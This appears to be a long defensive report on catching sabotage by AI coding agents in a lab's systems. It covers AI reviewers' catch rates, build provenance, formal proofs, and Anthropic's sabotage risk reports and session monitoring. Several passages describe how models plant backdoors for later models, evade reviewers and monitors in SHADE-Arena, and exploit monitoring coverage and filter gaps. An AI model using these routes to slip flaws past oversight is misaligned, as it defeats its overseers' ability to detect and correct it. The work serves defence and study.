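Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) reports an early test of deliberate flaws. One model tried to get several consequential bugs past another model reviewing its work. An attempt counted as a success only if the bugs stayed in the code for a simulated two weeks without looking suspicious enough to prompt further inspection. The attacker succeeded about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had set rules that favoured the attacker, and concluded that minimal safeguards were enough for the models of the time. Both models are now long out of date, and attackers have improved along with reviewers.

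Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, ran a much larger contest with newer models. They instructed six AI models to plant an exploitable flaw during maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries and to supply a working attack as proof. About a quarter of the attempts failed before review because the model refused or its attack did not work, which left 1,088 valid attacks. Three AI reviewers then had to find and repair the flaws, and the researchers reran each attack on the reviewed code. A reviewer got credit only if the attack stopped working, regardless of what its report said.

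Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The results depended heavily on the set-up. When the attacker made a single change and had only a description of the task, at most 2.3% of the attacks still worked after review. That rose to between 5% and 14% when the attacker also had the project's own solution to the task, and to between 17% and 24% when the reviewer had to check a run of 50 to 199 changes.

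On 143 of these longer cases, Sonnet 5 caught 80% when given the full run of changes and 90% when given only the relevant ones. Unlike the experiments on human reviewers, this is direct evidence for keeping reviews narrow, at least when the reviewer is an AI.

In 79 of its 100 misses, GPT-6-Sol edited the code but repaired the wrong part, and it left the code unchanged in the other 21. Many of those 79 attacks would not have reached production if the laboratory had held back every change the model objected to instead of accepting its repair. The value of this policy depends on how often the model also objects to harmless changes, which the catch rates don't measure because they cover only attacks.

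| Test | Flaws | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary bugs | Bugs that people later confirmed in open-source code | 71.9% for the best model | None available, since every change had a bug |
| Yang and colleagues, SecPRBench | Accidental vulnerabilities | 32.5% to 78.1% | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues, PRGuard | Vulnerable changes from histories and published fixes | 68% and 78% blocked | 10% and 8% |
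| Yang and colleagues, CyberDual | Flaws planted by AI models | 85% to 91% | Not covered by the catch rates |

Each test in the table defines success differently, so the rows are not a ranking and do not show that planted flaws are easier to catch than accidental ones. The CyberDual reviewers were looking for memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. In SecPRBench, models found an average of 73.1% of such errors but 51.5% of logic errors, which include access that never ends. In the study of ordinary bugs, performance fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private repositories, where reviewers more often needed to know the project to confirm a bug. A laboratory's internal systems probably resemble those repositories more than they resemble a public code library.

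### Can a model find flaws in its own code?

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave five models 50 short programming tasks each and used a mathematical solver to find code with a provable fault. They then returned 89 of the vulnerable samples to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18.

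So a model can make a mistake while writing code and notice it when asked to review the code, which is a reasonable argument for having agents review their work. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, and Mistral's perfect score may partly reflect this. Most of the models are also old, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool selected the flaws.

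The result is weak evidence about sabotage in a large system, partly because a short sample contains everything the reviewer needs. In SecPRBench, models found 69.6% of flaws whose cause lay in one file but 38.5% of those that involved five or more. Another reason is that nobody chose the flaws in *Broken by Default* to get past a reviewer. As with automated tests, an agent that can consult the AI reviewer before submitting could revise its code until it passes. A laboratory can reduce this risk by limiting how often an agent may ask for a review and by keeping every rejected draft.

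Self-review also does not protect against an agent that already knows about the flaw, and another copy of the same model may have the same harmful tendency. As far as anyone knows, the reviewers in these experiments had no such tendency, so the experiments do not test this case.

### Are two AI reviewers better than one?

As with two human reviewers, the gain from a second AI reviewer depends on whether it misses different flaws. Suppose each catches 60% of planted flaws. If their misses are independent, 16% of the flaws (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, so together they catch 84%. If they miss the same flaws, together they catch only 60%. If the second reviewer catches a share *c* of what the first missed, the pair catches 0.6 + 0.4*c*, which is 72% when *c* is 30%.

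CyberDual allows a realistic estimate of *c*. A reviewer from a second developer caught about two-thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed. For Opus 4.8, this would cut the share of attacks that survive review from about 11% to about 4%. But GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of attacks overall, so if its misses were independent of Claude's, only about 1% would survive.

All three reviewers missed the same 28 attacks. If their errors were independent, multiplying their miss rates for each type of task would give fewer than four shared misses. In SecPRBench, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, where independent errors would produce fewer than one. The overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the models think alike, since some flaws are hard for any reviewer. It is still a concern, because a capable saboteur would favour those flaws.

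Models share errors on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models improve. Code review differs greatly from answering multiple-choice questions, but if the trend holds there too, a second AI reviewer will add less as models improve.

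A model may also judge its own work too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code either in the conversation where they had just written it or in a new one. Models rated their code as more correct and less risky in the original conversation. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve a change that had followed an attacker's planted instructions when they reviewed it in the original conversation than in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A laboratory can remove much of this bias by starting every review in a new conversation, but this doesn't help with flaws that the model cannot detect in either setting.

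It is unclear whether the second reviewer should come from a different developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

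Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, correct each other's answers to 116 programming-contest problems. Claude's review raised the share of correct Codex programs from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Codex's review lowered the share of correct Claude programs from 91.4% to 82.8% because it broke more programs than it fixed. The problems had no security element, and neither reviewer could run the code. Still, the results are a good reason to test a particular pairing of author and reviewer before relying on it.

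Adding more AI reviewers is no substitute for other kinds of evidence, such as a practical test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious vulnerability, even though some had explicit instructions to argue against the claim. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. For the weights service, trying an evaluator's account on a simulated day fifteen would be more useful than another opinion about the code.

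### What AI review does well

The case for AI review is strong even with these limits. In all but a few of the SecPRBench cases, the project had merged the flawed change before anyone reported the problem. The best model explained 207 of the 265 flaws. The test includes only flaws that people eventually found, but an AI review before the merge could have found many of them much sooner.

An AI reviewer can also read every change, whereas about a third of changes at the software company described earlier got no human review. Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 1.4 minutes per SecPRBench review, at an estimated cost of $0.44, so reviewing 10,000 similar changes would cost about $4,400. An AI reviewer's attention to a change also doesn't depend on how many harmless ones came before, so the decline that psychologists find in people who rarely see a target should not apply in the same way.

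AI and human reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with people on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions, but it raised many additional issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. Earlier work by McAleese and colleagues, summarised in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), found that AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with the AI reported fewer of these false bugs than the AI alone. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful as an addition to a human reviewer than as a replacement.

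AI reviewers are also improving quickly. The best score in the study of ordinary bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. Any estimate of what AI reviewers miss or what AI authors can hide will soon be out of date.

### One sabotaged change in 10,000

Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 changes a week and one of them is sabotaged. Its AI reviewer has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. On average, it flags 0.9 sabotaged changes and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct. Checking all the alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 25 hours a week.

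One person could do that, but 1% is optimistic compared with the 8% and 10% that Chen and colleagues measured. The table shows that the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate and on which changes the laboratory sends to the reviewer. The last row assumes the sabotaged change is among the 500 most sensitive ones.

| Changes reviewed | False alarm rate | Alerts per week | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of checking |
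|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 101 | 0.9% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 8% | about 801 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 500 | 1% | about 6 | 15% | 1.5 |

Some of the 25 hours are useful, since some "harmless" changes contain honest mistakes worth fixing. But the checker also has to recognise the sabotage. If the checker recognises a planted flaw half the time in a 15-minute check, the combined detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. After a few months in which every alert has been false, the checker may recognise fewer than half of planted flaws.

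Open-source projects have already received more bug reports than people could check. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the curl project permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Those reports came from outsiders hoping for payment, so the confirmation rate does not measure an AI reviewer's accuracy. But 5% is more than five times the share of real alerts in the first row.

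A laboratory can catch more flaws by accepting more review work, but only up to a point. When Yang and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 inside a more thorough review program from Anthropic, it found 7.7 percentage points more of the SecPRBench flaws, at about ten times the cost. It also found six flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary review. Each of those six reports listed between 14 and 32 findings, and someone would have had to read them all to find the one that mattered. With OpenAI's security plugin, GPT-5.6 Sol returned fewer findings and caught 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws.

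Longer instructions don't reliably reduce false alarms either. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often flagged correct code as wrong, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. Reserving the strictest review for the most sensitive changes, as in the last row of the table, looks like a better use of people's time than applying it to every change.

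### When people defer to the AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's conclusion instead of forming one's own. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review. Those who had one accepted most of its findings and focused on the places it flagged rather than searching elsewhere. This appears to be the controlled study of AI-written reviews mentioned earlier.

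Another worry about sabotage is that people will trust the code when the AI reviewer finds nothing. A developer surveyed in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That is one person's opinion, but it describes the danger well. Suppose an agent plants 100 flaws and the AI reviewer misses 10. A person who reads the code independently and catches half the flaws in it would find 5 of those 10, but she would find none if she approved whatever the AI passed.

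False alarms can instead make people too quick to dismiss the AI's comments. In the same industrial study, developers closed 26.2% of the comments without acting on them. This was often sensible, because some were trivial or wrong, but the habit could lead people to dismiss the comment about the evaluators' access too.

For changes to systems like the weights service, a laboratory could hide the AI's findings until the human reviewer has recorded her own verdict. That way, she would search the whole change, including the parts the AI did not flag, and could still use the AI's findings before the merge. This takes more of her time than starting from the AI's list, which is a good reason to reserve it for the most sensitive changes.

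## What protects a system when review misses a planted flaw?

Human and AI reviewers read source code, but a laboratory's servers run a package built from it. A build system makes this package by compiling the code (translating it into a program that machines can run) and adding outside libraries. Configuration can also change how the code behaves. For example, the evaluators' end date might be in a settings file that an administrator can edit after the review. An organisation can also release files that differ from the source it shows to reviewers.

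A laboratory can check that the running program matches the reviewed source. This check does not protect against a flaw in the source itself, such as access that never expires. For those flaws, the laboratory needs either a proof about what the code does or limits on the harm the code can cause.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into updates of Orion, a software platform sold by the US company SolarWinds. SolarWinds found that the attackers had worked in its automated build environment and had not modified its source code repository, so even a perfect review of every source change would have missed the backdoor. According to KPMG's *Working together to mitigate the threat of future malware attacks*, the product also shipped with a valid SolarWinds signature. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the attackers had altered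 Orion before SolarWinds signed it.

SolarWinds lacked an independent check that its finished product matched its source. In NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, estimates that 18,000 customers may have downloaded the tampered code between March and June 2020, though far fewer suffered an intrusion.

*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) describes how one of the victims, the security company FireEye, discovered the backdoor. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye checked and learned that this employee had not. More than 100 staff investigated. After exhausting almost every other lead on how the intruders got in, they took apart FireEye's copy of the SolarWinds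 software and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, about nine months after the first affected downloads.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that XZ Utils, a data-compression package for Linux, contained a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 (late February 2024) and 5.6.1 (9 March). The backdoor could compromise SSH, a common way of logging in to a remote machine. Part of it existed only in the released files, so someone who read the repository would not have seen that part. Nobody had an effective check that the release matched the repository. Such a check would have exposed the difference, but it would not have shown that the rest of the code was safe, because the repository also contained malicious material.

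The developer Andres Freund found this backdoor because logins on his Debian Linux systems were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) writes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he suspected Debian's own package before tracing the problem to the XZ project. He published his report on 29 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release.

In both cases, somebody investigated a small oddity that most people would have ignored. A laboratory shouldn't count on similar luck. Both backdoors had side effects while they were in use, but the flaw in the weights service causes nothing unusual until somebody exploits it, and even then the exploit may look like an ordinary permitted request.

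### Provenance and the SLSA build levels

Provenance, the verifiable record of where software came from, addresses the gap between source and package. For the weights service, it would work like this:

1. The build platform fetches the merged source from the official repository.
2. It runs the build steps in a separate environment.
3. It calculates the package's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package.
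4. It creates and signs a record that links the digest to the source version, build steps, settings and platform.
5. Before a server runs the package, deployment software verifies the signature and digest, compares the other entries with what the laboratory expects, and rejects any mismatch.

Comparing the source's record with the expected repository provides the protection. An unofficial copy can have an accurate record, and only this comparison would reveal that the copy is unofficial. The comparison also covers build settings, which NIST's framework addresses in practice PW.6.

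SLSA's *Build* defines levels for how far a user can trust the record of how software was built. At Level 1 the record only has to exist, which helps with honest mistakes such as building the wrong version, but forging it is trivial. At Level 2 a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build, by requiring that builds cannot influence one another and that build steps cannot access the signing key.

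The difference between SLSA Levels 2 and 3 matters more when an AI agent writes the code. SLSA describes Level 2 as deterring people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs, and an AI agent has no job to lose. A laboratory that lets agents write build steps should therefore require Level 3 for any service that guards model weights.

Even SLSA Level 3 depends on a build platform that has not been compromised. In its discussion of SolarWinds, SLSA claims only that the higher levels would have made it harder for the attackers to forge provenance and keep their access. An attacker with full control of a platform can make it sign a false record, so an agent should never have administrator rights on the platform that builds the code it writes.

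Outside libraries are another gap. A build level covers one package and not the libraries that go into it, so the weights service could reach Level 3 while including a library with no provenance. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, proposes a Level 4 with a complete record of everything a build used, and a separate set of levels for dependencies. One reason is the Shai Hulud family of worms, which spread through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. A malicious package stole passwords and other credentials during installation, then used them to publish malicious versions of more packages. If the signing key had been within reach, the attacker could also have forged provenance. The draft therefore calls for keeping that key away from any process that has run a dependency's code.

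### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical package. A laboratory can use this to check its build platform by building the same source version on two independent platforms and deploying only if the packages' digests match. If an attacker who controls one platform alters its package, the digests will differ and the package won't be deployed.

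SolarWinds adopted a version of this idea after the attack. In 2022, it announced a build process that uses short-lived environments, produces identical output from identical inputs, and runs parallel builds to help detect unexpected modifications. This description comes from the company itself and does not include test results.

The comparison protects the system only to the extent that the platforms are independent. SLSA warns that if all of them run the same pipeline software, one vulnerability in it could compromise them all. Two platforms maintained by the same AI agent would have a similar weakness. Some builds are also hard to reproduce, and SLSA says that several independent in-house platforms are likely to be prohibitively expensive for closed-source software. Expense is a weaker objection for a laboratory that does this only for the few small services guarding its weights.

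None of this would catch the flaw in the running example, because provenance and reproducible builds can show that a program matches its source but not that the source is harmless. The provenance could be genuine and the two packages identical, and both packages would still give the evaluators permanent access because the reviewed source does. SLSA's list of threats it does not currently address includes tricking a reviewer into approving bad code and approving code without really reviewing it.

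### What if the compiler is compromised?

Two platforms can also produce the same bad package if they use the same corrupted compiler. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) made this problem famous by explaining how a compiler could add malicious behaviour that does not appear in any source code, including its own. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). Recompiling the compiler from clean source may not help, because the corrupted version does the recompiling and can corrupt the result.

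*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) offers a practical test for a suspect compiler, A. An earlier compiler, P, supposedly produced A from A's source code. The tester needs the source code for both A and P, and a separate compiler, T.

1. Use T to compile P's source. Call the resulting compiler X.
2. Use X to compile A's source. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

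In symbols, Y = c(source of A, c(source of P, T)), where c(*s*, *k*) is the result of compiling source *s* with compiler *k*.

X and P will probably be different files, because different compilers produced them. But they come from the same source and should behave the same way, so they should produce identical output when they compile A's source. If Y matches A, then A corresponds to its source, provided the test's assumptions hold. If they differ, A may be corrupted, or the cause may be innocent, such as a timestamp or an unrecorded setting. Wheeler recommends first repeating A's original build to rule out such causes, but found that this often fails because organisations don't keep all the necessary information.

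The separate compiler can be slow or otherwise unsuitable for everyday use. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this test. Wheeler proved mathematically that the method works under its stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

Like provenance, Wheeler's method still leaves somebody to review the source, because it shows only that a compiler matches that source. It is worth using on any compiler that a laboratory's agents maintain, with a separate compiler that those agents have never edited. For the weights service, an ordinary flaw in the source is a more pressing concern, because an agent that can get one past review doesn't need to corrupt a compiler.

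### Proving what the code does

Formal verification, the mathematical proof mentioned earlier, is the one method here that can find the missing end date directly. Its starting point is a specification, a precise written statement of what the code must do. For the weights service, let *s* be the moment the evaluators' access starts. The specification could be that for every evaluator account *e* and every time *t*:

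allow(*e*, *t*) ⇒ *s* ≤ *t* < *s* + 14 days

Under this specification, the service may let an evaluator read the weights only within the two weeks. A test checks only the accounts and times its author chose, but a proof covers every account and time. The planted flaw lets an evaluator read the weights on day fifteen, so there is no valid proof that the code meets the specification, even if every reviewer missed the flaw and the agent did its best to get the code approved.

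However, the specification leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only evaluator accounts. If the agent's change also lets some other account read the weights, the proof still succeeds.
- It covers only this service, and a backup copy of the file may be available through another one.
- It takes the time from the service's clock. If the clock is wrong, access can continue past the real deadline.
- It covers permission to start reading. A download that begins on day fourteen could finish on day fifteen.
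- It does not require the service to be useful. Code that refuses everybody satisfies it perfectly, so the laboratory needs another statement that evaluators can read the weights during the two weeks.

People therefore have to review the specification. Its most likely fault is an omission, which is hard to notice. In the 2021 experiment described earlier, far fewer reviewers noticed a missing limit on a number than noticed a textbook vulnerability. The specification is still easier to review than the service, because it is one line long and the engineer who made the request can compare it with what she asked for. A laboratory should require two people to approve any change to the specification, as it would for the service, and should prevent the coding agent from editing it. The same controls should apply to anything the proof assumes, such as a correct clock.

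Formal verification has remained rare because a proof can take experts much longer than writing the code. AI could change this, and researchers are testing language models on producing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. Proofs are especially useful when their author is untrusted, because a relatively small program, the proof checker, verifies each step without relying on the author.

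But a high success rate on such tests shows only that the checker accepted the proofs, not that the specifications covered what mattered. An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can prove something true but useless. It is better for people to write the specification and for the agent to write the code and proof, with the checker running where the agent cannot alter it. The laboratory still needs provenance, because a proof about source code gives little assurance if the servers run something else.

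### Limiting the harm from an undiscovered flaw

Other controls can reduce the damage from a flaw even when nobody knows it exists. For example, Ramakrishna told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software worked only if Orion had internet access, which it did not need to operate. A customer that had blocked this access would have been protected without knowing about the backdoor.

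The principle of least privilege is to give each account and program only the access it needs. A laboratory should apply it to its coding agents, for example by keeping them away from live weights, signing keys and deployment settings. But limits on an agent's account do not apply to the code it writes. Once the weights service is running, a flaw in it has the service's permissions, which must include reading the weights. The laboratory therefore has to restrict the service as well, for instance by having a separate system delete the evaluators' accounts after fourteen days. This would end their access even if the service would still allow it.

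Someone other than the agent should also own the tests and logs. If the engineer writes a test for day fifteen before the agent starts work, and the agent cannot edit it, the agent cannot weaken the test to get its code to pass. If someone else owns the logs, the agent cannot stop the system from recording who read the weights. An alert can then check each reader against a list of authorized people that the laboratory keeps outside the service.

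A log records a read only after it has started, so logging works best alongside a control that slows theft. Suppose someone steals an evaluator's login. The weights file is 2 terabytes, and the network limits outside accounts to downloading 100 gigabytes a day, so a full copy would take 20 days. If someone sees an alert and closes the account within a day, the thief has at most 5% of the file. Without the download limit, the thief might copy the whole file before anyone read the alert.

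In a staged release, the weights service might handle 1% of requests with the new version for a day, then 10%, then all. Practice PS.4 in NIST's draft framework recommends staged release and rollback, which work well against faults that cause errors.

Staged releases do very little against a dormant flaw, which has no effect until a certain time or event. If a release is complete on day three and the flaw activates later, the measurements taken during the release will show nothing wrong. Extending the release to three weeks might not help either, because even if the flaw activates in that time, a read that the service permits produces no error. Engineers can set the clock forward on a test copy to look for problems on later dates, but that won't reveal a flaw that depends on some other event.

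Rollback also requires someone to know about the problem and which version was the last good one. A user who went back one release from XZ 5.6.1 would have installed 5.6.0, which also had the backdoor. The longer a flaw stays dormant, the more stored versions contain it.

Logs have a similar weakness, since they show nothing until somebody uses the flaw. Least privilege and formal proof do not depend on the flaw being used, so a laboratory should rely on them most for its most sensitive services.

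| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance, checked before deployment | Packages from the wrong source, build steps or platform | Flaws in the reviewed source | An honest build platform and correct expectations |
| Reproducible builds | Tampering on one build platform | Flaws in the source or its libraries, and a corrupted compiler that both platforms use | Independent platforms and identical inputs |
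| Diverse double-compiling | A compiler that does not match its source | Malicious code in the compiler's source | A separate compiler that does not affect the result |
| Formal verification | Any behaviour that breaks the specification, including a dormant flaw | Anything the specification omits | Human review of the specification and a sound proof checker |
| Least privilege | Harm that needs access the agent or service does not have | Misuse of access that the service needs | Accurate permissions that the agent cannot change |
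| Separately owned tests | Flaws that break a test the agent cannot weaken | Cases that nobody thought to test | A test author who understands the request |
| Separately owned logs | Continued use of a flaw, once somebody responds to an alert | A dormant flaw, and harm done before the response | An independent list of who should have access |
| Staged release | Widespread harm from faults that show up early | Dormant flaws and flaws that cause no errors | Measurements that reveal the fault |
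| Rollback | Continuing harm from a known fault | Stolen data and flaws that nobody has found | A stored version without the flaw |

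## How do AI laboratories check AI-written code in their own systems?

Anthropic has published three reports on the controls it uses against sabotage by its own models and how far it trusts those controls. Anthropic (2025) is a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, released in October and based on evidence up to 20 August. The *Sabotage Risk Report*, released in February 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic's staff used most at the time. The *Risk Report* (2026), released the same month, covers the company's activities as a whole, and its section on sabotage is nearly identical to the Opus 4.6 report.

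In all three, Anthropic puts the risk that its models' own actions contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". It bases much of this conclusion on evidence about the models' aims and the limits of their abilities, and less of it on code review than one might expect.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they then knew of no complete document of this kind from another leading developer. The accounts from Google and Meta described earlier cover ordinary development, not sabotage.

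### Backdoors for a later model to use

Anthropic divides the risk of sabotage into pathways. In one, a model working at Anthropic today could plant backdoors in the company's systems for a later model with harmful aims to use. The backdoors would have to be fairly easy for later models to find, hard for people to notice, and useful enough to make Anthropic's systems much easier to compromise. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic adds that the model might give engineers innocent explanations for suspicious code.

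Anthropic judges that planting a backdoor for a later model to use would take few harmful actions, but very difficult ones. A backdoor that the later model can easily find may also be visible to today's reviewers. If finding it takes a much more capable model, that model could probably break in without it. This leaves the saboteur a narrow range in how hard the backdoor can be to find.

This reasoning is persuasive if the later model has to search for the backdoor without any clues to its location. It is weaker if models from one developer tend to make similar choices, since a successor might search the places where its predecessor would have hidden a backdoor. The shared errors described earlier make such similarity plausible but don't establish it.

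### Three factors, all rated moderate

Anthropic lists three factors that make harm through this pathway unlikely. It gave each the same rating in the pilot and in the Opus 4.6 report.

| Factor | Rating | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Likely lack of propensity | Moderate | Tests and everyday use showed no consistent dangerous goals. In 2026 Anthropic also cited simulations of high-stakes code changes, in which it saw no competent, consistently subtle sabotage |
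| Monitoring and related safeguards | Moderate | Staff who notice odd behaviour, automated monitoring of coding sessions, and review of pull requests |
| Standard security measures | Moderate | Limits and monitoring on network traffic to the internet and between computing clusters |

Code review is therefore part of one factor. Anthropic says review offers some extra assurance on this pathway because security-relevant code gets reviewed more consistently than early research code. The ratings are verbal judgements, so nobody can multiply them to get a probability. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise estimate.

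The table doesn't list limits on the model's abilities, but much of the table depends on them. Anthropic lists limited ability as a separate factor only when it directly stops a pathway. More often, Anthropic treats it as the reason fairly simple monitoring is enough. If a new model is better at subtle sabotage, the "moderate" rating for monitoring should fall even if the monitoring stays the same.

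Part of the pilot's evidence on ability came from a test called SHADE-Arena. A model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete the side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of runs when it could reason privately. It never succeeded when the second model could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task despite instructions not to.

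For Opus 4.6, Anthropic measured how well the model solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. It succeeded about half the time on problems that take a person roughly 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem five times. Anthropic infers from this that a complex plan for sabotage would probably have to appear in text that a monitor or a person could read. That seems reasonable for an elaborate backdoor, but leaving the end date out of the weights service requires almost no planning.

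### Does catching a few attempts suffice?

Anthropic argues that catching a fairly low percentage of backdoors is probably enough, because a handful of clear cases would lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. It doesn't claim that its checks would catch most backdoors.

Suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Its chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one attempt, 65% for 10 and about 90% for 22. The argument is therefore strong for a persistent saboteur but weak for one that needs only a single backdoor. Anthropic itself rates this pathway as needing few harmful actions.

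Engineers also have to recognise when a flaw they catch is deliberate. Anthropic's argument refers to "unambiguous" attempts, but access that never expires looks like an honest mistake. A reviewer who spots it will probably add an end date and approve the change. This protects the weights from that flaw, but Anthropic learns nothing about the model's aims and has no reason to search the model's other work.

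### What people and AI models read before a merge

Anthropic states that people review part of its research code, and a large majority of the nontrivial code that directly serves infrastructure or model development, before it enters the company's shared codebases. These reviews would presumably cover the weights service.

In its short description of human review, Anthropic doesn't specify how many people must approve a change, whether the engineer who instructed the agent counts as an approver, or how often reviewers catch planted flaws. For change-management practices, it refers readers to a separate document on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the stronger safeguards it applies to its more capable models.

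AI review expanded between the reports. In the pilot period, a Claude model checked changes to some substantial parts of the main shared codebase for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The last check could catch the missing end date. However, Anthropic's most security-critical code went through a separate review that did not use this tool.

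Anthropic planned to extend AI review and thought it would probably catch most backdoors, but the pilot gives no detection rate for this tool. By February 2026, the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic described the review as automatic but "non-blocking", so code can be merged even if Claude objects. Anthropic no longer mentioned the exception for security-critical code in that description, but did not say the exception had ended.

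A non-blocking reviewer makes sense if false alarms are common, but it means that only the human reviewer can stop a change at this step. Anthropic has since described human review as a bottleneck, so human reviewers are probably under more pressure now than in February.

The AI reviewer was the immediate predecessor of the model whose work it checked. Anthropic tested whether its models favour their own output when grading and found effectively no such preference in Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but two unbiased models can still miss the same flaws.

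Where appropriate, Anthropic also tests whether new infrastructure code follows security rules. For example, if two machines should not be able to exchange network traffic, a test checks that they can't. The day-fifteen test suggested earlier for the weights service would be one such test.

### Monitoring the coding sessions

Anthropic also monitors the actions its agents take before submitting a change. An AI model reads records of other models' sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and flags suspicious actions. The monitor flags actions after they happen, so it can prompt an investigation but cannot prevent them.

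| | Pilot, summer 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, for over 90% of employees | 10% of code edits and commands | At least 10% of code edits and commands |
| Flags a week | On the order of 10 | On the order of 10,000 |
| What a person reads | The flagged actions | Summaries of the flags left after filtering, and about 20 full transcripts |
| Detection rate on simulated subtle attacks | 50% | 91% of 187 |
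| Detection rate on simple attacks supplied by AISI | 70% | 100% of 37 |
| False alarm rate reported with these results | About 0.1% | None |

Opus 4.5 also flagged 98% of 46 attacks supplied by other outside researchers, and all 5 real sessions that Anthropic had edited to include harmful actions. The newer monitor is probably much better than the 2025 one, but the improvement from 50% to 91% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate for 2026, because a monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. Anthropic attributes the increase in flags to greater use of Claude Code, but the number rose about a thousandfold, so a lower threshold or a different way of counting may also have contributed.

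Anthropic's monitor raises 10,000 flags a week, too many for people to read. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filters out common kinds of false alarm, and an AI tool summarises the rest. A researcher then reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts, or 0.2% of the original flags. The researcher does not see sessions that the filter wrongly discards, and Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter.

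The 10% coverage understates how much the monitor examines, because it reviews the other actions in the session as well as the one selected. If an agent plants a flaw and then makes nine more edits, selecting any of those ten actions will include the flaw in the monitor's review. If each has an independent 10% chance of selection, the chance that the review includes the flaw is 65%. If the flaw is in the agent's last edit, the chance is only 10%.

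The detection rate for the whole process could be far below 91%. Suppose the monitor sees the flaw 65% of the time and flags it in 91% of those cases. Suppose also that the filter keeps 80% of real attacks and the researcher recognises half of those, although these two figures are invented. The overall detection rate would be 0.65 × 0.91 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 24%. The true figure could be higher or lower, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had not evaluated its monitors from end to end.

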